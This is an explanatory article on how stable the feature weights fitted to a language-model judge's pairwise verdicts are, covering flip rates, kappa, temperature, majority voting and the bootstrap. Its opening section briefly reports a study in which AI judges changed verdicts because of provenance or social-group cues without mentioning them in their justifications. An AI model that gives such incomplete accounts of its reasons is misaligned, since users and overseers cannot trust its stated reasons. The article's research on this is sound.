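# How stable are feature weights fitted to the verdicts of a language-model judge? Sampling variance, repeated verdicts and the bootstrap

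## How weights are fitted to a judge's verdicts, and why they move

A language-model judge is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers use judges to compare chatbots and to label training data, because human raters are slow and expensive. A prompt and its two responses form a pair. Each query to the judge about a pair is a call, and the judge's choice is a verdict.

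A list of verdicts shows which responses won but not why. A judge will write out a justification if the prompt asks for one, but the justification can omit what mattered. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added cues about provenance, date and social group to the prompts of several judges, and the judges often changed their verdicts without mentioning the cue. It is safer to infer the reasons from the verdicts themselves. Researchers measure how the two responses in each pair differ (in length, correctness or tone, for example), call each measured difference a feature, and look for the weighted sum of features that best predicts which response wins. A feature's weight is its coefficient in that sum.

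Fitted weights are appealing because a dozen numbers can summarise ten thousand verdicts. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (2024), which covered 32 language models, found that advanced ones such as GPT-4-Turbo favour correctness, clarity and harmlessness, while people are less sensitive to errors. The weights behind such a finding are estimated from one batch of verdicts, and another batch would give somewhat different weights.

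### The logistic model

A verdict has only two outcomes, so the weighted sum has to become a probability. Logistic regression does this with an S-shaped function, σ, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

P(first response wins) = σ(b + w·x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the list of feature differences (first response minus second), w is the list of weights, and w·x is the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … over all the features. The intercept b measures how much the judge favors the response shown first. When the two responses match on every feature, x is zero and the first response wins with probability σ(b), which is one half only if b is zero. Fitting the model means finding the b and w that make the observed verdicts most probable.

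Position can have a large effect on a judge's choices. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked five models to choose between short items such as two baby names, and showed every pair in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the name presented first in 82% of comparisons, which corresponds to a b of roughly 1.5. The other four models did so in 51% to 57%. If the longer response also comes first in most pairs, a fit without b will attribute the effect of position to length. Randomising the order is the usual protection against this. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) uses a single position coefficient for all its features, but the fitted scores hardly depend on that simplification when the order is random.

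If p is the probability of winning, the odds are p/(1−p), and under the model their logarithm is b + w·x. Raising a feature by one unit therefore adds its weight to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e raised to the weight. Suppose length has a weight of 0.5 and is standardised so that one unit is one standard deviation of the length differences across pairs. An extra standard deviation of length then multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.5, or about 1.65. This raises the longer response's probability of winning from 50% to 62%, but from 90% to only 94%, so a weight has no fixed equivalent in percentage points. Blumer and colleagues therefore report each weight as the gain over 50% in an otherwise even pair, which is 12 points for a weight of 0.5.

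All of this assumes that the other features are held equal. But long responses also tend to be detailed, so the regression has to divide the credit between length and detail. As Blumer and colleagues note, it may shift weight from one feature to a correlated one that predicts better. The weight on length therefore depends partly on which other features the researcher included.

### A short history: human judges first

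Psychologists fitted weighted sums to people's judgments long before anyone fitted them to those of language models. In 1947 Egon Brunswik suggested using multiple regression to do this, and his "lens model" describes a judgment as a constant plus a weighted sum of observable cues. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies the same formula to language models to check whether they weight cues as an organisation does.

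*The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) describes two people who rated the intelligence of 100 others from nine scores each, then rated the same profiles again several days later. One rater's repeat ratings correlated 0.88 with the originals, and the best weighted sum of the nine scores correlated 0.95 with the ratings. No formula can predict the part of a rating that fails to repeat, so 0.95 was about as high as this rater's consistency allowed. The other rater was nearly as consistent (0.84), but the weighted sum reached only 0.83. After an allowance for inconsistency, the formula still missed about 18% of the variance in those ratings, so that rater was doing something repeatable that the nine weights did not capture.

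Hoffman used the word "paramorphic" to mark the limits of what such weights show. The word comes from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite share the chemical formula CaCO₃ but differ in crystal structure. The formula is true and useful, but it does not specify the structure. Similarly, even weights that predicted a person's judgments perfectly would not reveal how the person combines the cues, because different procedures can produce identical judgments. The weights fitted to a language-model judge also describe its behaviour, not its internal computation. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the same caution about their own weights in *JudgeProfile*.

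Hoffman also worked through an example in which one cue correlates 0.40 with the judgment, a second cue has no correlation with the judgment, and the two cues correlate 0.71 with each other. Regression then gives the second cue a standardised weight of −0.57, even if the judge never saw it.

Ten years later Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether the weights could predict more accurately than the people whose judgments they were fitted to. In his data, 29 clinical psychologists had classified 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic from 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted one regression to each psychologist's ratings and compared its output with the patients' actual diagnoses. The regression was more accurate than the psychologist in 25 of the 29 cases, but the average correlation with the diagnosis rose only from 0.28 to 0.31. He argued that people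 rate the same case differently on good and bad days, whereas the weights preserve their strategy without this day-to-day error.

The regressions' advantage decreased as the fitting sample got smaller. Among 200 patients from one clinic, every regression outperformed the psychologist it modeled when Goldberg fitted and tested on all 200. When he fitted the 11 weights on about 33 patients and tested on the rest, the regression did better in only 62% of the comparisons. Part of that drop comes from the harder test of predicting for new patients, but even on new patients, the regressions did worse when fitted to smaller samples.

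*Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) extended weight fitting to language models. It proposed compositional preference models as a more readable kind of preference model (a program that scores responses the way people would). A language model first scores each response on 13 features, such as helpfulness, factuality and readability, with one prompt per feature. The method rescales the scores to mean 0 and variance 1, subtracts the second response's scores from the first's, and fits a logistic regression to the differences to predict which response people chose. With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the largest weights on a set of helpfulness comparisons were 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235 for enough detail and 0.187 for factuality. With Flan-T5, a smaller model, a feature about considering the context had the largest weight, 0.420. Both fits used the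 same human choices, so changing how the features are measured is enough to reorder the weights.

Go and colleagues also trained pairs of these models on separate subsets of the data, and found that above about 500 comparisons the two models scored responses consistently. But two models can give similar scores to a response while weighting helpfulness and detail quite differently, so this result doesn't show that the weights are stable.

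Their weights are per standard deviation of a single response's score. The difference between two unrelated scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large, so the 0.246 for helpfulness would be about 0.35 per standard deviation of the difference. Weights from different studies can't be compared without knowing what each study standardised.

The regression is the same when a judge's verdicts replace people's choices. The main change since then is where the features come from. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), software finds the differences that matter, and a language model describes each one from the five most extreme examples. A second model then checks the description against 100 further examples.

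### Two reasons for a weight to move

In an invented but typical example, a team has N = 1,000 pairs and calls the judge once on each, so k, the number of calls per pair, is 1. The team fits the logistic model with length as one of several features and gets a length weight of 0.50. If it repeated the whole study, it would get a different weight, for two separate reasons.

One reason the weight moves is that the judge can change its verdicts. A language model normally draws its output at random from a range of possible outputs, so a new call on the same pair can give a different verdict, especially when the two responses are close. When the judge compares the same 1,000 pairs again, some verdicts change, and the weight changes with them.

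The weights also move because they depend on which pairs are sampled. Another 1,000 pairs from the same source would contain different prompts and responses, with peculiarities that the features don't capture, such as a joke that falls flat or a table that is hard to read. Length may also count for more in some kinds of prompt than in others. Each batch has a different mix of these things, and the mix affects the fitted weight. Similarly, for the less predictable of Hoffman's human raters, 18% of the variance was repeatable but not captured by the formula.

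Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes this separation for scores on benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which developers test models. He calls the scatter from answering the same questions again prediction noise, and the scatter from drawing other questions data noise. By the law of total variance the two add up exactly. Written for a fitted weight ŵ, with pairs in place of questions and calls in place of answers, the law reads:

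Var(ŵ) = E_pairs[Var_calls(ŵ)] + Var_pairs(E_calls[ŵ])

E_pairs[Var_calls(ŵ)] is the variance from judging a fixed set of pairs again, averaged over the sets that could have been drawn. Var_pairs(E_calls[ŵ]) is the variance between sets of pairs that would remain even if the team repeated its calls until the chance in the verdicts averaged out. Making more calls per pair reduces only the first term, while adding more pairs reduces both.

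Even if a judge always gave the same verdict on a given pair, the fitted weights would still vary from one set of pairs to another. Wang describes a model that always gives the same answer to a given question and is right on half of all possible questions. On random sets of 100 questions, it will average 50 correct with a standard deviation of 5, only because the sets contain different questions. Blumer and colleagues account for this in their significance tests. They collected 20,000 comparisons in each domain by showing each of 200 pairs in two orders under 50 wordings of the question, but they set the sample size at 200.

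Which source is larger has to be measured. Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions and typically found more prediction noise than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, data noise was usually less than half as large as prediction noise. These figures are for differences in accuracy between two models, and there is no good reason to expect the same ratio for a judge's weights.

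### Standard error, confidence interval and bootstrap

If the team repeated its study many times, each time with 1,000 fresh pairs and one call on each, the length weights would scatter around a central value. The standard deviation of that scatter is the standard error, which is 0.10 in the running example.

The team has only one study, so it has to estimate the standard error from the data it holds. For logistic regression there is a formula, approximately

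SE ≈ 1 / √(N × v × (1 − R²))

for a standardised feature, where v is the average of p(1−p) over the pairs, with p the fitted probability that the first response wins, and R² is the share of the feature's variance that the other features can predict. With 1,000 pairs, v = 0.2 and no overlap between length and the rest, the standard error would be 0.07. If the other features predict half the variance of length, it rises to 0.10. Correlated features thus make a weight less certain as well as harder to interpret. N sits under a square root, so halving the standard error takes four times as many pairs.

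A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. When the scatter is roughly bell-shaped, the estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the central value in 95% of studies, so the 95% interval for the length weight is 0.50 ± 0.196, or about 0.30 to 0.70. Over many studies, 95% of intervals built this way would contain the value that an unlimited supply of pairs would give. As odds multipliers, the ends of this interval are 1.35 and 2.01. The team can be confident that longer responses tend to win, but less confident about how much length matters. If another judge, tested on its own 1,000 pairs, had a length weight of 0.65 with the same standard error, the gap of 0.15 would be about one standard error of the difference (0.14), which is no evidence that the two judges differ.

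The formula relies on assumptions, among them that the logistic model is right and that the verdicts are independent of one another. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, needs fewer. It treats the data at hand as a stand-in for the population and imitates the drawing of new samples:

1. Draw 1,000 pairs at random from the team's 1,000, putting each back after drawing it. Some pairs turn up twice or more, and about 37% do not turn up at all.
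2. Fit the model to this redrawn set, each pair keeping its own verdict, and note the length weight.
3. Do this a few thousand times.

The standard deviation of the recorded weights estimates the standard error, and the range of their middle 95% can serve as a confidence interval. The procedure isn't specific to logistic regression, so it also suits fits with extra steps, such as a penalty on large weights, that have no simple formula for the standard error.

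"Bootstrapping" has an older, unrelated meaning in the literature on human judges. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) uses "bootstrapping models" to mean regressions of a judge's predictions on the cues, like those Goldberg fitted. These regressions involve no resampling.

With one call per pair, resampling the pairs also resamples their verdicts, so the team's bootstrap includes both sources of variation and should give an estimate near 0.10. It can't separate the two sources, because a single verdict doesn't show whether the judge would return it every time or only slightly more often than not. The only way to find out is to call the judge on that pair again.

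## How often a judge reverses its own verdict

Suppose the team calls the judge ten times on one of its 1,000 pairs, changing nothing between calls. Nine verdicts favour the first response and one favours the second. The best estimate of the verdict probability p, the chance that a call on this pair favours the first response, is 0.9. Another pair splits six to four, so its estimated p is 0.6. Researchers summarise such splits with several statistics that are easy to confuse.

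### Measuring repeatability

The flip rate is the share of calls on a pair that give a verdict other than the most common one for that pair. Over many calls it approaches p or 1−p, whichever is smaller, so it is 10% for the first pair and 40% for the second.

The disagreement rate is the chance that two calls on the same pair give different verdicts. This happens when one call favours the first response and the other favours the second, in either order, so the probability is 2p(1−p). That is 18% at p = 0.9 and 48% at p = 0.6. Judging every pair twice and finding the share of verdicts that changed would measure the disagreement rate.

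A flip rate based on only a few calls tends to be too low. Three calls on the p = 0.6 pair are unanimous 28% of the time (a flip rate of zero) and otherwise split two to one (a flip rate of one third). The average flip rate is 24% instead of 40%, because flips are counted against whichever verdict won those three calls. The disagreement rate, which compares every call with every other, doesn't have this bias and averages 48% whether the team makes three calls or fifty.

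Neither rate allows for agreement by luck, and two calls to a judge that picked at random would still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement between two rounds of calls, and p_e is the agreement expected if the rounds were independent but each kept its own share of verdicts for the first response. Kappa is 1 when every verdict repeats and 0 when the rounds agree no more often than expected by chance.

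Kappa only makes sense for a set of pairs. On a single pair with p = 0.9, two calls agree 82% of the time, but chance agreement is also 82%, so kappa is 0. In a set where the favourite comes first in half the pairs (p = 0.9) and second in the other half (p = 0.1), two rounds still agree on 82% of pairs, but chance agreement falls to 50%, so kappa is 0.64. If every pair is as close as the second example, with p at 0.6 in one half and 0.4 in the other, the rounds agree on 52% of pairs and kappa is 0.04.

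The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between pairs, as opposed to between calls on the same pair. If a verdict for the first response counts as 1 and a verdict for the second as 0, it equals

ICC = Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

where p̄ is the average of p over the set. In the clear set, p is always 0.4 away from its average of 0.5, so the correlation is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64. It matches kappa because, for two rounds by the same judge, the two formulas are algebraically the same. The intraclass correlation also works for numerical scores, such as marks out of ten.

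| Statistic | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, many calls | 10% | 40% |
| Flip rate, average over sets of three calls | 9% | 24% |
| Disagreement rate | 18% | 48% |
| Kappa or intraclass correlation, for a set of such pairs with the favourite first in half | 0.64 | 0.04 |

### Most flips come from a minority of pairs

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) used two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges and called them 50 times each on 29 pairs of responses. The prompts covered ten kinds of task, from coding to ethics. One response in each pair came from GPT-4o-mini and the other from GPT-4o. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs that were close in quality. When the judges scored the responses separately, the two sides averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The judges could also declare a tie.

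The mean flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, or 13.6% overall. The medians were only 4% and 6%, because most pairs hardly flipped. In the pair-by-pair listing, 11 pairs never flipped with GPT-4o-mini and 14 never flipped with GPT-4.1-mini (the paper's summary gives 8 and 10). With each judge, 8 of the 29 pairs (28%) had a flip rate above 20%. The highest was 56%, on a reasoning question where GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict was a tie, with 44% of the calls. A flip rate can exceed 50% only when there are more than two possible verdicts.

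Yagubyan interprets the mean as roughly one verdict in seven changing on a rerun. That is too low, because a rerun compares two calls, and either can differ from the majority verdict. Applying 2f(1−f) to the flip rate f of each pair in the listing gives an average disagreement rate of about 18% for each judge, or more than one verdict in six. Counting ties raises the rate slightly.

The pairs on which a judge reverses itself can differ from one judge to another. On one math question, GPT-4o-mini flipped its verdict in 46% of calls and GPT-4.1-mini never did, while on an ethics question the rates were 0% and 38%. Across all 29 pairs, the two judges' listed flip rates correlate at only about 0.1. Both judges were steady on knowledge and roleplay questions, but GPT-4o-mini was least steady on coding (39%) and GPT-4.1-mini on reasoning (32%). Each category has only two to four pairs, so none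 of these differences is statistically reliable.

The small number of pairs also makes the mean flip rate imprecise. Even with 50 calls per pair, the 95% interval for GPT-4o-mini's rate runs from 7.7% to 19.4%. Both judges come from one provider and date from 2024 and 2025. Ordinary pairs are less evenly matched than these, so a typical set should produce fewer flips.

But other judges have been less consistent, even on pairs that weren't selected for being close. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight models three times each on 761 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn chatbot conversations. The most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of the comparisons. On the rest, at least one of the three verdicts differed, so its flip rate over three calls was at least 13%, almost the same as Yagubyan's result.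 But its disagreement rate was at least 26%, against about 18% for Yagubyan's judges. The two flip rates look similar because using only three calls biases Qwen3-32B's flip rate downward.

Haldar and Hockenmaier report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement. It works like kappa but handles any number of rounds, and it can count a change from a win to a tie as a smaller disagreement than a full reversal. Qwen3-32B scored 0.563, a version of DeepSeek-R1 0.507 and Llama-3.1-70B 0.265, all well below the customary threshold of 0.8. Alpha hardly changed in early trials with up to ten rounds, since running more rounds gives a more precise estimate of a judge's disagreement with itself without reducing that disagreement.

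Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, varied how close the answers were in quality. For each of 650 questions, they collected six answers from models of very different ability and another six from a single model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. Judges were about three times as inconsistent on the second set, where the answers were closer. They swapped the order of the responses between the two calls they compared, so their measure of inconsistency includes the effect of order as well as chance.

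### How many calls settle a majority

A team can make its labels more stable by calling the judge several times and keeping the most common verdict. To find out how many calls this takes, Yagubyan repeatedly drew small random samples from the 50 calls and checked whether each sample's majority verdict matched the majority of all 50. A single call matched 86.6% of the time, three calls about 90%, and 11 calls 95%.

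The figure of 11 is an average over pairs with very different needs. At p = 0.9, a majority of three calls already picks the judge's favourite 97% of the time. At p = 0.6, a majority of 11 picks it only 75% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 65 calls. Yagubyan's pairs divide in the same way. Three calls were enough for 95% on the 14 pairs with a mean flip rate below 10%. On the other 15 pairs, it took 15 calls to reach 90%, and even 50 calls didn't reach 95%. (The abstract ties the 15 calls to the 95% target, but the results give them for 90%.)

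An average over many pairs is much steadier than the individual verdicts. Feng and colleagues ran two judges ten times and found that their overall inconsistency score had a standard deviation of less than 0.3 percentage points. They take this as a sign that the score captures something fundamental about the judge, but the score averages 15 pairs for each of 650 questions. If each of those 9,750 pairs independently had a 30% chance of an inconsistent result on every run, the average would still have a standard deviation of only about 0.5 points. A fitted weight also pools many pairs, so the number of calls it needs has to be calculated separately from the number needed to settle a single label.

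### What temperature adds, and what remains at zero

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible token. When the temperature setting is 1, the model draws the next token according to these probabilities. Lower temperatures make the most likely tokens more likely still. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so repeated calls should give identical output.

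Yagubyan made ten more calls per pair at temperature 0. The mean flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a pre-registered audit of essay scoring, measured how much temperature contributes to the variance between repeated scores. Twelve models each scored 977 Brazilian exam essays three times at temperature 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them then scored a sample of the essays at temperature 0. Depending on the model, the 0.7 setting accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance. One model gave identical scores every time at temperature 0. The pre-registered plan covered this check for only six models, and Sunkavalli added the other five later. These percentages don't convert into flip rates, because scores can shift by a few points without changing which essay ranks higher.

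Repeated scoring accounted for only 7.8% of the total variance in the essay scores. Another 14.3% came from models disagreeing with each other about particular essays in ways that persisted across calls, and 16.7% came from some models being harsher overall. Averaging more calls reduces only the 7.8%. Sunkavalli expresses this as a dependability coefficient,

φ(k) = σ²_essay / (σ²_essay + σ²_rep / k)

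where σ²_essay is the variance between essays, σ²_rep is one model's variance between repeated scores and k is the number of calls. Nine of the twelve models reached 0.80 with a single call, and the other three with two. Some of these highly repeatable models still scored essays more than 100 points below the human reference on average.

Newer models are not perfectly repeatable at temperature 0 either. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges at temperature 0, with caching off so that no call could return a stored answer. They repeated each comparison three to five times for 16 of the judges. Test-retest reliability, the agreement between repeated verdicts on the same pair, averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one response is objectively correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, scored about 0.98 on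 both. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning where models had it, so judges that reason at length before answering may behave differently.

The variation in verdicts that remains at temperature 0 comes partly from computer arithmetic. A computer stores numbers to a limited precision and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of research by the company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

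The order of additions inside a model depends on how many requests the server is handling, because the server processes requests that arrive together as a batch, and the batch size affects how the hardware groups its sums. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation of why the output of hosted models varies: "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies". The company rejects the more common theory, that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, as the main cause.

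These tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens has the higher probability. Once a different token is chosen, every later token depends on a different text. This has more chances to happen when a judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, because it generates more tokens. Thinking Machines Lab has published code that makes the results independent of batch size. A team that runs its own judge can use this code, but a team that calls a hosted model can't control how other customers' traffic affects the batch size.

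A judge can give steady verdicts at temperature 0 even when a pair is close. If it answers with a single token and picks the first response with probability 0.6 at temperature 1, it will pick that response nearly every time at temperature 0, just as it would if the probability were 0.9. The verdicts no longer show which pairs were close, and this changes the size of the fitted weights.

Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that turning sampling off also makes judges less accurate. They had the same three models label summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their source articles. Without sampling, accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points below the average sampled run, a gap no larger than the usual difference between runs. The majority label from three sampled runs was 1.4 to 3 points more accurate than the unsampled label. These results favour voting over a single call, but they give little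 evidence that a single sampled call is more accurate than an unsampled one.

### Presentation order and wording

Rounding may not explain all of Yagubyan's remaining flips, because Yagubyan randomised the order of the two responses on each call. A judge that always chose the response shown first would have a flip rate near 50%, even though its behaviour was completely predictable.

Yagubyan's paper doesn't make clear whether the 13.6% flip rate includes order effects, because it uses "A" both for GPT-4o-mini's response and for the response shown first. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, A won the majority in 21 of 29 pairs. Yagubyan reports this as position bias but concedes that the model may simply prefer its own writing. If the verdicts were recorded by response rather than by position, the flip rate includes order effects, and 13.6% is an upper limit on how often an identical call would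 differ from the majority.

The results at temperature 0 fit this interpretation. GPT-4.1-mini still flipped on 7 of the 29 pairs. Its average flip rate on those seven was about 33%, close to the 38% that ten randomly ordered calls would give if order alone decided the verdict. For GPT-4o-mini, Norman and colleagues found that swapping the order changed the verdict on 12.7% of MT-Bench comparisons at temperature 0. In Yagubyan's design, that would produce a mean flip rate of about 5%, more than the 2.8% observed. Order could therefore account for most of the flips that remained at temperature 0, but only calls in a fixed order could confirm this.

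Repeating calls in a fixed order can't reveal a position effect. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, among the highest of any judge. Yet when they showed every pair in both orders, the share of wins for the first position was 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. Feng and colleagues swapped the order of 1,120 pairs and found that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of them, a small Qwen model on 44% and Llama3-8B on 76%.

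The wording of the instructions also matters. Yagubyan wrote a second judging prompt and tried both versions on ten of the pairs with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, making 20 calls per pair with each version. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases, two with GPT-4o-mini and three with GPT-4.1-mini. Chance would explain about one of the five, since a majority of 20 calls differed from the majority of 50 about 3% of the time. The second prompt also told the judge to think step by step, so it was more than a paraphrase.

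### The same judge on different items

Kappa was 0.64 for a set of clear pairs and 0.04 for a set of close ones, though the same judge could produce both values. Kappa also depends on how often the favourite comes first. If it comes first in 90% of the clear pairs instead of half, two rounds of calls still agree on 82% of them, but kappa falls from 0.64 to 0.39 because chance agreement is higher.

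In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 180 short science answers against lists of ten points each. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on every point was known in advance. KR-20, a standard measure of how much the items on a test rise and fall together, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a value this low does not by itself indicate a mediocre judge.

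The judge was wrong on 4.72% of the points. Zhu simulated judges with that error rate and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 ranged from 0.01, when all the answers were equally good on average, to 0.68, when they varied widely. The near-perfect match in the real data was partly luck, because this judge's errors clustered within questions, which raised the coefficient. If the errors had been scattered at random, it would have been about 0.47.

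KR-20 uses a single round of calls, so Zhu's numbers don't apply directly to repeated verdicts. But the intraclass correlation also compares the variation between items with the total variation, so it also shrinks when the items are alike. Yagubyan reports intraclass correlations of 0.58 and 0.77 for the two judges' scores out of ten, and describes the lower one as poor to moderate. Nearly all of those responses were good, so there was little variation to detect. Repeated scores for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If the quality of the responses had varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would have given a correlation of about 0.92.

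Agreement with outside labels depends on the items too. In Norman and colleagues' comparisons, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B had almost the same kappa against human preferences on MT-Bench (0.49 and 0.47), but on JudgeBench they scored 0.88 and 0.28.

The disagreement rate also varies with the pairs, but it can be read directly as the share of verdicts that would change on a second round. To measure how much its own 1,000 verdicts depend on chance, the team has to repeat the calls on a random sample of its own pairs, with the same temperature, prompt and ordering.

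## What temperature and vote-counting do to the size of a weight

Suppose the team now calls its judge eleven times on each of the 1,000 pairs. It can fit the model to all 11,000 verdicts, or reduce each pair to its most common verdict and fit the model to the 1,000 majority labels. The length weight could be 0.50 with all the verdicts and 1.35 with the majority labels. More data won't close that gap, because the first weight describes how length affects a single verdict and the second describes how it affects the majority of eleven.

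### Three targets

The team might want to know how much a feature changes the chance that a single verdict from the judge, under fixed settings, favours a response. A developer who labels training data with one call per pair would naturally want to estimate this.

A developer who takes the majority label from k calls will care instead about how much a feature changes the chance of winning that vote. The size of this change depends on k.

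The third target is the verdict at temperature 0. If the judge answers with a single token, this is also the majority verdict over a very large number of sampled calls. But a judge that reasons before answering can give one verdict at temperature 0 and a different one in most sampled calls.

### Temperature and a single-token verdict

A language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and the temperature T divides the logits before the model converts them into probabilities. Suppose the judge answers "A" for the first response or "B" for the second, and the logit of A exceeds that of B by g. Ignoring all other tokens, the first response wins with probability

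p = σ(g/T)

With a gap of 1, it wins 73% of calls at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5.

If the features account for the gap exactly, so that g = b + w·x, the log-odds at temperature T are (b + w·x)/T. Sampling at temperature T therefore multiplies the intercept and every weight by 1/T. A length weight of 0.50 at T = 1 becomes 0.71 at T = 0.7 and 1.00 at T = 0.5. A tone weight of 0.25 becomes 0.36 and 0.50, so length still counts twice as much as tone. At T = 0 the weights have no finite value, because the first response wins whenever b + w·x is positive and loses whenever it is negative, so larger weights always fit the verdicts better.

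In practice the features never account for the whole gap. The peculiarities of each pair add an amount u, which the regression can only treat as noise. Lowering the temperature reduces sampling randomness but doesn't change u. If u follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, a length weight of 0.50 at T = 1 rises to only 0.56 at T = 0.7 and 0.66 at T = 0. A standard deviation of 2 isn't extreme, since a u of 2 turns an even pair into one the first response wins 88% of the time.

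Many systems also apply a top-p limit, which discards unlikely tokens. With top-p at 0.95, a letter with at least 95% of the probability is chosen every time, so the verdict probabilities no longer follow σ(g/T) at the extremes.

The 1/T rule need not hold for a judge that reasons first. Temperature then acts on every token of the reasoning, which has usually settled the verdict before the judge writes it. Suppose the first word of the reasoning commits the judge to one of four arguments. One argument has probability 0.4 and favours the first response, while the other three have probability 0.2 each and favour the second. At T = 1 the second response wins 60% of calls. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become proportional to the squares of their original values, so the first response wins 57% of calls, and at T = 0 it wins every call.

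Rescaling the weights cannot reproduce that reversal. The ratios between weights can also change. Suppose excessive length gives the judge many possible objections, each fairly unlikely, while a factual error gives it one obvious objection. Length will then lose influence relative to correctness as the temperature falls.

### Keeping every verdict

If sᵢ of the k calls on pair i favour the first response, the fit chooses b and w to maximise

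Σᵢ [sᵢ log pᵢ + (k − sᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)], where pᵢ = σ(b + w·xᵢ)

The team can enter each pair as k separate rows, as one row with the count sᵢ, or as one row with the share sᵢ/k. If k is the same for every pair, all three give identical weights. The expected share equals the verdict probability for any k, so the fit still estimates the weights for a single call, and extra calls only reduce the scatter. The standard errors that software prints for separate rows will be too small, though, because all the rows for a pair share the same u.

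Converting each share into log-odds and running an ordinary linear regression is a mistake, because a pair with a unanimous verdict has infinite log-odds, and with a few calls per pair most verdicts are unanimous.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether language models choose a statement more often as its desirable property gets stronger. They used 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements. Each comparison took 20 calls, ten in each order. For each ladder and comparison statement, they fitted a logistic regression to the number of times each of the seven versions was chosen, with a slope for the change in log-odds per rung.

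In a separate test, Ajayi and colleagues checked whether the rung could predict verdicts that the model had not been fitted to. They first assigned each comparison, with all its calls, to either the training set or the test set, and then expanded the counts into single verdicts. Otherwise verdicts on the same pair would have appeared in both sets, and the predictions would have looked better than they were.

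All these calls used temperature 0, so for models that answer directly, the ten calls in one order should be nearly identical. A count of 10 out of 20 then probably means that the model chose by position, not that it was undecided.

The regression on counts also has no position coefficient, so pooling both orders flattens the curve. For a judge with an intercept of 1.5, like Claude Haiku 4.5 in Blumer and colleagues' comparisons, a length weight of 0.50 would shrink to about 0.30 when the pair is nearly even. Entering the two orders separately and fitting the position coefficient b avoids this.

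### Majority labels

With three calls, the first response wins the vote if it wins all three or exactly two, which has probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

Around p = 0.5 this rises 1.5 times as fast as p itself, so the fitted weights are 1.5 times as large. For any odd k the factor is

k × C(k−1, (k−1)/2) / 2^(k−1)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. The factor is 1.875 for five calls and about 2.7 for eleven, and it grows roughly as 0.8√k.

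In the running example, one standard deviation of extra length raises a response's chance of winning an otherwise even pair to 62% in a single call, 68% in a majority vote of three and about 80% in a vote of eleven. The judge's preference for length is the same in every call, but taking the majority amplifies its effect on the verdict.

No single multiplier converts majority-label weights back into single-call weights, because the factor varies with the pair. It rises towards (k + 1)/2 as the pair gets further from even, which is 2 for three calls and 6 for eleven. As k increases, the weights grow without limit if the weighted sum accounts for the gap exactly, but level off at their temperature-0 values if pairs have peculiarities that the sum misses.

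| How the verdicts enter the fit | Length weight, features account for everything | Length weight, u has a standard deviation of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One call, or all k calls, at T = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One call, or all k calls, at T = 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Majority of 3 calls at T = 1 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Majority of 11 calls at T = 1 | 1.35 | 0.63 |
| Temperature 0 | no finite value | 0.66 |

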